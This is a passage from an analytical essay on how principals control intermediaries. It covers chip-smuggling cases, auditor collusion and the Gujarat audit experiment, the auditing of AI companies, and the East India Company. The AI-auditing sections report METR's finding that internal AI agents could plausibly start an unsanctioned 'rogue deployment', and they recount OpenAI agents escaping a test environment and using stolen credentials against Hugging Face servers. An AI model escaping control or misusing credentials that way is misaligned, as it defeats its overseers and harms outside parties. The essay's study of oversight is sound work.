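Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the inspector has a separate chance of spotting each dummy. An inspector who does not know what a real server looks like inside will probably miss every one. If only one inspector in ten can tell the difference, a single inspector will succeed at most 10 percent of the time, however many boxes that person opens. Improving the test is usually better than enlarging the sample. A dummy will not start up, so the chance of finding one returns to about 95 percent if the inspector plugs in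 each of the 29 machines.

The inspector also has to choose the sample, because a warehouse owner who picks the boxes can make sure they are all genuine. Under a January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China, an independent laboratory can test a sample rather than every chip. According to JD Supra, the laboratory picks the sample, works in the United States and must not be controlled by a Chinese company.

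### The Supermicro indictment

Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, is a California company that builds servers, many of them with Nvidia chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with it: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not charge or name Supermicro, but the company has confirmed that the case concerns its people.

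No jury has yet tested the prosecutors' account, which the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises. Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. It bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth went this way. (The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 ordered, and the Justice Department puts a figure on diversion only for those few weeks.)

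Supermicro's compliance staff noticed that the orders were growing. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Nonpro Archive's detailed account of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

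In August 2025 the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say that the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas and that the real machines were already in China. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* cites the indictment as saying that one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers.

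The Commerce Department carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, and attached them to the dummies and their boxes. Warehouse security cameras recorded them. EconoTimes reports that, according to prosecutors, Sun then posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered questions.

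If the account is right, a bigger sample would not have helped. When every machine on show is a dummy, even an inspector who recognises only one dummy in ten has a 95 percent chance of spotting at least one after checking 29. The August team counted 2,107 servers, but it would have learned more about whether they were real by switching on a handful. The serial number stickers were also a weak point, because a label can be moved to another machine with a hair dryer. A number stored in the electronics is much harder to move, and an inspector can read it only by running the machine.

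The holds on shipments were potentially the strongest control, since they applied while Supermicro still had the goods. In the formula, a hold works like a seizure because the reseller never gets G. But sales executives, who wanted the sale, could apparently get the holds lifted. The alleged conspirators could therefore get around several people whose job was to stop the shipments, not only the auditor with a conflict of interest.

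### Where the case stands

Sun has since pleaded guilty. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, to smuggle and to obstruct justice. His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not proved anything against these two, who worked inside the company. The penalties are also slow. Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, more than two years after the busiest weeks of shipping.

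Supermicro presents itself as a victim of the three men. Its independent directors hired a law firm and forensic accountants to investigate, and the company announced the results in August 2026. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the investigators found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the alleged smuggling or that the company had sold controlled products to banned customers. Supermicro disciplined or dismissed several employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules.

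These findings are narrower than they sound. The finding about "current" managers did not cover Liaw, who had already left. The finding about banned customers is consistent with everything in the indictment, because the alleged method was to sell to a customer who looked permissible. The announcement gave little detail and did not mention Liaw by name or the grand jury subpoena the company had received in June.

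It was also the second such investigation in two years. In 2024, after the accounting firm EY resigned as Supermicro's auditor, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. According to the prosecutors' dates, the scheme was already running by then. Eleven clean files can give little reassurance. If one transaction in ten had been a diversion and the reviewer could always recognise one, 11 random picks would have found at least one about 69 percent of the time. If the false paperwork fooled the reviewer nine times out of ten, the figure would be about 10 percent.

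### What stopped other shipments

Other American cases show which checks smugglers did and didn't get past. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, pleaded guilty in 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips through his company, Hao Global. According to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*, Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a North Carolina supplier after acknowledging in writing that controlled goods could not leave the country without a licence. The first chips went to Singapore as "Computer Servers" and then to Hong Kong.

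Hao Global is close to the case in the bottom row of the table above. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the prosecutor's description of it as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", which was funded by more than $50 million in transfers that investigators traced to China. A fine would not have deterred such a company, and it had no legitimate business to lose, so the threat of punishment had to fall on Hsu personally. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China before investigators shut the operation down.

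The checks that worked were physical. In February 2025 Commerce Department agents stopped 32 of Hsu's chips in Atlanta. In May an undercover agent at a New Jersey warehouse watched workers replace Nvidia labels with labels for an invented brand, SANDKYAN, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day. In that investigation, prosecutors accused an executive of a Beijing-owned firm of helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips and of telling them not to reveal that the goods were going to China.

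Paper checks look weak by comparison. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a Florida case. The buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. A supplier might have stopped the purchase by asking why an estate agency needed AI processors. In a Los Angeles case, the documents gave Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. Neither required a licence at the time, so a customs officer reading the documents would have found nothing wrong. Defendants in a March 2026 case allegedly planned to use Thailand in the same way, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

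This comparison is somewhat unfair to paper checks, because court records contain their failures but few of their successes. When a supplier turns away a suspicious customer, there is usually no crime and no indictment. We also can't estimate p, the probability of detection, from prosecutions, because nobody knows how many schemes investigators missed. One Taiwanese case does include a total as well as a count. Prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers entered China.

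### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that only wants computing power can rent chips in someone else's data centre instead of smuggling them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and how a $1.2 billion deal gave the Chinese technology company Tencent access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. Tan, writing in May, considered such rentals legal.

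BIS changed its export rules for advanced chips on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

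The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's peak calculating speed by the length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it, or 334 of the newer B200s. If INF Tech's chips were B200s, it was renting about seven times the limit. Tan thought 2,300 chips enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one, so the rule covers customers well below the frontier. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across them.

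The rule makes data centres answerable for their customers. The supplier has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the operator is also directly liable, even if it had no part in importing the chips, and that a later switch to a forbidden use counts as a new transfer that needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

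The supplier is supposed to look even further down the chain. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. (Reselling access to a finished model raises problems of its own.)

A data centre is a much better target for penalties than Hao Global was. Its building cannot disappear overnight and it needs new chips every few years, so both F and V are large. BIS can also put pressure on the host country's government. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the measures the agency may consider against countries that tolerate evasion. The same rule requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the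 recipient has American headquarters or an American parent, which deals with the gap in the Los Angeles case. But nobody can seize computing power after the customer has used it, so the harsher condition, G < p(F + V), applies, and whether penalties deter depends heavily on p.

Some violations will be easy to find, such as a contract for 15,000 chips in Tencent's name, because an operator knows how many chips it has and how many each account has reserved. It is much harder to establish who is behind an unfamiliar name. Tan points out that anonymous shell companies can hide their owners, virtual private networks can hide where users are, and a customer can divide its training among several clusters. Someone who rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators would be under the limit at each, although training a single model across all five would be awkward and might itself count as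 linking them.

How the chips are used is even harder to check. The rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, if the exporter files a report. To confirm that a customer does nothing else, the operator would have to examine the work running on its machines. Cloud companies have the technical means to do this, but Tan notes that they generally say they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy.

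Here the data centre, which the customer pays, holds the logs and the off switch that make hosted access easy to supervise. BIS relies on a chip supplier to question the data centre about its customers, and both companies earn more if the answer is reassuring. The presumption of knowledge partly makes up for this, since BIS no longer has to prove what a supplier knew when the data centre refused to answer. It helps much less when the answer is false, because a shell company with convincing ownership papers can pass a customer check, much as a dummy server with the right sticker passed a count. Tan also cites official assessments that enforcing hardware controls alone had already stretched BIS thin.

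National Law Review interprets the rule as covering only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Virginia. Tan had warned that closing only the foreign route would push customers towards the American one. This gap may matter less than it appears, because the American government has more legal and practical power to monitor activity on its own territory.

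BIS may also lack the authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale recalls that the agency used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not an export. The firm also notes that BIS supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence to export chips for a data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of its computing power, and it has invited companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator that shares this view has little reason to come forward, and may take the threatened penalties less seriously until a court has ruled on them.

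## Auditors and evaluators: checking the checkers

Inspection deters cheating only if the inspector reports what is there. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, one of the accused arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An auditor is another intermediary, and the principal often can't tell whether it did the inspection or what it found. Its honesty depends largely on who selects it, who pays it, who can dismiss it, and what it gains by keeping quiet.

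### What a false report is worth

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled a principal who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor checks a sample of the parts the worker makes and reports how many are faulty. If the principal can see every payment between the supervisor and the worker, a flat salary is enough to get honest reports, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

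Now suppose the worker can pay the supervisor secretly. Any penalty for faulty parts is then money that the two can share by hiding the faults. In Tirole's example the supervisor becomes worthless, and the principal would do better not to hire one. (The result is this extreme because the principal in the example has no other source of information about quality.)

The condition for collusion in the version Tirole published in 1986 is simple. Let B be what the checked party gains from a false report, and w the reward the principal offers the checker for a true one. Collusion pays when

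B > w

because the checked party can offer slightly more than w and keep the rest. Take a factory that would have to buy a $5,000 filter if the auditor told the truth. An auditor on a flat fee earns the same either way, so w is 0 and a small bribe is enough. A $2,000 reward for the truth doesn't help, since the factory can offer $2,500 and still save $2,500.

The principal could pay $5,000 for every violation reported, but this is expensive and would tempt auditors to invent violations. Rewarding accuracy is safer but requires a second measurement to compare with the first. If a back-check exposes a false report with probability q, and exposure costs the auditor D, collusion pays only when B > w + qD. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent and an exposed auditor loses a licence worth $30,000, qD is $6,000, and the factory can no longer afford the bribe even if w is 0.

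Tirole thought the hidden payments mostly took forms other than money, and that long relationships made such bargains easier to keep. He cites the sociologist Crozier, who found that foremen in the French state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers. In Tirole's view, this helps explain why organisations bring in outside consultants and why governments keep moving officials around.

In most commercial auditing, the audited company openly chooses and pays its auditor. Nobody has to offer a bribe, because strict auditors lose clients to lenient ones. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes paying a supervisor to misreport from paying one to stop looking. A cheap audit with a narrow scope can have the same effect as paying the auditor to stop looking, without anyone falsifying a finding.

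### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Under the original system, each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

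Everyone involved nevertheless thought the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the area, cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to audits by private firms. A random draw put 233 of them into the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

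- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
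- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93 percent of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

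The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, which makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28 percent. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's habits probably explain this, since honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened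 closure or cut off utilities in fewer than a tenth of cases where a plant was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold.

The size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

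### What the bundle hides

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because they were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them one by one. Weaker evidence suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. This interpretation assumes that nothing else affecting the auditors' reports changed at the same time.

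The bonus can hardly explain the whole result. The gap between the best and worst rates was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, and a factory facing closure could easily have matched that with a bribe. Auditors may have feared losing their certificates, or plants may have found it hard to arrange a corrupt deal with a stranger they might never meet again. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Back-checks alone would still leave plants free to rehire lenient auditors. If only the fee rose, auditors could keep the extra money without doing more work, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements.

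The same team ran a parallel experiment, described in a longer report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The regulator raised its own inspections from 1.4 to 3.1 a year at a random half of a larger group of plants. It issued more than twice as many citations there, but the estimated fall in pollution, 0.10 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.08, was not statistically significant. The difference between the results of the two experiments could easily be chance, so they do not establish that honest audits work better than extra inspections.

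The proper audits and back-checks cost about $580 more per plant each year, which is cheap if the fall in pollution is real and lasting. But the test lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the back-checkers. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor with no input from auditors or the regulator's staff, and plants pay a fixed price.

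### How much an AI auditor can see

AI evaluators have the same conflicts of interest, and the developer also controls the models, logs and staff they need to examine. This second problem was much smaller in Gujarat, because an engineering college with the right equipment can measure what comes out of a chimney.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal led by Miles Brundage of the auditing research institute AVERI, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a reader can have in their conclusions. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The proposal describes this level as the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for frontier developers. An AAL-2 audit, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, covers risks across the company, uses more non-public information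 and accepts fewer of the company's claims without checking them.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company on anything that mattered. Auditors today therefore can't rule out such deception.

The levels mainly concern what an auditor can find out. An auditor with perfect access might still soften its report, so the proposal includes separate safeguards for independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. The proposal also calls for urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

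To oversee the auditors, the proposal recommends an accreditation programme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors". The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model is the American PCAOB, which has supervised the auditors of public companies since a 2002 law created it. Separately, AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers would fund published assessments of how good the audits are. (The co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits.)

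Such a body could raise both q and D in the collusion condition. That would help a good deal, but the American model still let companies hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly, but the rule did not pass. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

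### METR's risk report

The most detailed public account of such an arrangement comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust against attempts to stop it.

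Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write as they work. The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

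A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself. It could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the first disclosure, but it could not veto the public report. To give notice, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor corrections and additions in response to comments. Some earlier agreements had required a company's approval to publish, so the new terms made METR more independent.

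The right to withdraw silently is a serious weakness, because a company could read its private report before deciding whether to stay. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, the public report would list the same four names as if only those four had ever joined.

Redactions are a smaller concern. METR mentioned only those it judged highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and says it left no other important ones unmentioned. But it says its need for good relations with companies affected the design of the exercise and some later decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

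METR stands by its conclusions, and these are small concessions. They also show that paying auditors from a central pool would solve only part of the problem. METR attributes the pressure to its need for working relationships and does not mention fees. A non-profit that found other donors would still need a company's permission to examine the company's internal models.

### The OpenAI dismissals

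An evaluator also needs people inside the company who can explain what happened and where to look. The company can dismiss those people without changing the evaluator's contract.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, which released a detailed report in late August, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). By early October, OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

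Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

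ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's account in full. OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it also uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter describes. It denies that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary critical of OpenAI, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company suspected the three researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

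The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the further breach, and the only public account of what the company told the researchers is their own. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, but if the researchers are right, it punished somebody for helping an auditor it had invited.

Either way, employees have a reason to tell the next evaluator less, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs and do not know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. The researchers say they fear this effect, though nobody has measured it. The evaluator would have trouble noticing, because it does not know what employees have left out. The written agreement between company and evaluator could partly remedy this by setting out what employees may share and through whom.

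### Auditors by the end of December

Outside auditing of AI companies is about to become more common. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

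CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House announced deadlines on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. (The December announcement names SpaceX in place of xAI.) The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors would presumably audit against.

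| New system in Gujarat | White House accord and deadlines |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Each company hires its own auditor |
| A central pool paid a fixed fee | No central pool or set fee |
| Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings | No back-checks required |
| Accurate auditors earned more in the second year | No reward for accuracy |
| Reports went to a regulator that could shut plants down | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

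On paper, this is weaker than even Gujarat's old system, which had certified auditors and a limit on how long one firm could keep a client. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that it also does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safeguards and give it a narrow list of things to examine. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are real. Individual companies may do more than the accord calls for.

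The Gujarat system would need changes to work for AI. There are few qualified evaluators to draw from at random. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive, as it surely is in AI.

Back-checks would also need a different design for AI auditors. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified five of those audits, and each had an independent 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked was 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. An AI auditor that did one audit a year would face only a 20 percent chance. A better design would have a second evaluator repeat a random portion of the tests in every audit. Models suit repeat testing better than factories do, because a developer can preserve the exact version that the first evaluator tested, whereas a plant's emissions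 change from day to day.

Another way to test auditors is to plant a problem and see whether they report it. In their longer report, Duflo and colleagues describe the economist Rahman's suggestion that an employer secretly add $20 to a cash register and see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought it impractical to make factories pollute more as a test. With AI, a developer could train a separate copy of a model with a hidden fault and give it to the evaluator. This would not put the public at risk if the copy stayed in a secure test environment. But someone other than the developer would have to choose the fault, because the developer could pick one that is easy to find.

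### When company-funded access helps

There is a good case that all this sets the bar too high, and that access on a company's terms is better than none. Illinois will not require yearly audits until 2028, and until then a company that dislikes an evaluator's terms can usually refuse. METR offered companies a silent exit to keep good relations, and it got to see models and information that outsiders normally do not. If it had insisted on stricter terms, it might have had less to report.

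The Gujarat figures give a rough idea of how reliable a friendly auditor's report is. In the old system, about 56 percent of readings were truly within the limit, but auditors reported about 85 percent. If auditors never invented violations, a reported pass was correct about 66 percent of the time, not much better than the 56 percent chance that any reading was within the limit. In the new system, the same calculation gives about 92 percent. Reported violations were believable in both systems, because an auditor who depends on the plant has no reason to make one up.

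A company-funded evaluation is most useful when it contains bad news. METR's conclusion that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment is more credible because the four companies that gave it access had an interest in a milder verdict. A clean result from an auditor that the company chose and can drop deserves much less weight, and it may do harm if regulators, insurers or customers treat it as a reason to stop checking. In Gujarat, the regulator distrusted the audits so much that it barely reviewed them, which limited the deception but meant that plants paid for reports nobody used.

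Some improvements would preserve evaluators' access and cost companies fairly little. Evaluators could publish the list of participants and the scope of the work before testing begins, so that a withdrawal or a narrowed scope would be visible. Companies could also pay the whole fee in advance. A 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies similarly required upfront payment for ratings. Advance payment makes it harder for a company to withhold money over an unwelcome verdict, but the company can still choose a different evaluator the following year.

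## Dependence and the threat of dismissal

The threat of dismissal works only if the intermediary values the relationship and the principal can manage without the intermediary. Under those conditions, it should be the easiest control for a principal to use, because dismissal doesn't require a fine or proof that would satisfy a judge.

The formula for resellers took the principal's side for granted. Once the goods have gone, a reseller stays honest only if G < p(F + V), where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of discovery, F the fine and V the future business at stake. But the reseller loses V only if the principal really ends the relationship. If r is the chance that a principal who discovers cheating goes through with dismissal, the condition becomes

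G < p(F + rV)

Suppose an intermediary can gain $10 million by cheating and has an even chance of being discovered. Discovery would bring a $5 million fine, and dismissal would also lose it $30 million of future business. If dismissal is certain to follow discovery, the expected loss is $17.5 million, which exceeds the gain. But if the intermediary thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the principal would dismiss it after discovery, the expected loss falls to $5.5 million and cheating is profitable.

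The value of r depends on what dismissal would cost the principal. Suppose a bad contractor will do another $9 million of damage before its contract runs out, and replacing it early would cost $12 million. Carrying out the threat would leave the principal $3 million worse off, and the contractor can do that sum too. (A principal with many contractors may still dismiss one at a loss, to impress the others.)

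### The governor's dilemma

Principals often hire an intermediary because it can do something they cannot. In *Competence versus control*, Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020) argue that this makes competent intermediaries inherently hard to control. A principal, which they call a "governor", turns to intermediaries for expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to get things done. The better an intermediary supplies these, the more the governor depends on it and the less the intermediary has to obey. Tight control, however, can destroy the competence the governor wanted. If a finance minister dictates interest rates to the central bank, for example, investors stop believing the bank's promises about inflation. Having to choose between competence and control is the *governor's dilemma*.

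Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* discusses the book on the dilemma edited by Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl. It lists four ways to manage the dilemma: delegation, orchestration, trusteeship and cooption. In a *trusteeship*, the governor hands over authority and gives the intermediary wide discretion over its use, as governments do with independent central banks. In *cooption*, the governor enlists a party that has abilities or authority of its own and keeps strong control over how that party uses them.

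Arrow and Holmström had located the trouble in information, so that it would vanish if the principal could see everything. Abbott and colleagues think the deeper trouble is power, since a principal may know exactly what an intermediary is doing wrong and have to put up with it. Holmström's model leaves this out. The owner of the machine writes the contract and need offer only what the repairman could earn elsewhere, which makes sense when another repairman is available on the same terms. (Other economists do study bargaining power and contracts with gaps in them, so the quarrel is mainly with the basic model.)

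The two views imply different spending. The principal should buy logs and audits if the problem is information, but if the problem is power, it should pay for a second supplier or for staff who could take over the work, even though either may sit idle for years.

### Servants six months away

The English East India Company was founded in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its directors in London had to control employees who were about six months away by letter, and the British state later had to control the Company itself.

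The Company called its employees servants and paid them very little. In the early eighteenth century a writer, the lowest grade, earned £10 a year after five years in India, and a member of a governing council £80, according to the lawyer Courtenay Ilbert's *Government of India*. Servants made most of their money by trading on their own account, with the help of Company resources. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu 2005) finds that this private trade and the threat of dismissal made the contracts work. Salaries and the bonds that servants posted before they started did little. Private trade supplied the V that salaries did not, because a servant who was dismissed presumably lost the use of Company resources.

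The victory at Plassey in 1757, which made the Company the strongest power in Bengal, upset this arrangement. A parliamentary committee later counted £5,940,987 in known payments by the princes and other inhabitants of Bengal between 1757 and 1766, excluding the grant to Robert Clive, the commander at Plassey. That is about £594,000 a year, or the old salaries of some 7,400 council members. A man who could take a fortune home within a few years had little reason to fear dismissal. Clive later tried to stop the bribes by giving senior servants shares in the Company's salt monopoly, which he estimated would bring a colonel at least £7,000 a year.

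### Why Parliament kept the Company

Parliament had already tried to replace the old Company. In 1698 it chartered a rival in return for a loan of £2 million at 8 percent. The old Company subscribed £315,000 of that capital, and it still had the equipment and the established position in India that the trade required. Without comparable trading posts and people who knew how to run them, the new company's legal right to trade proved worthless, and the two companies merged over the following decade.

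After that the state sold extensions. It got an interest-free loan of £1.2 million in 1707, another £200,000 and a lower interest rate on the old debt in 1730, and more than £1 million at 3 percent in 1744. The Company had become a creditor of its principal, the state, as the General Farm had in France. Each expiry date gave ministers some leverage, and they used it to get cheap credit when they could have asked for better conduct.

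In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. This gave the Company a tax base, and it soon had an army of about 30,000 men. Parliament responded by demanding £400,000 a year, which gave the Treasury its own interest in the revenue. Milestone Documents' *British Regulating Act* recounts that many members of the Commons also had personal stakes in the Company or were influenced by its lobby. Roman senators with hidden shares in the tax companies had been in a similar position.

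The money ran out within seven years. Wars were expensive, and servants diverted much of the revenue to themselves. The famine of 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's people. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 percent or more until July 1772, when they admitted that they were £1,293,000 short of what they had to pay in the next three months.

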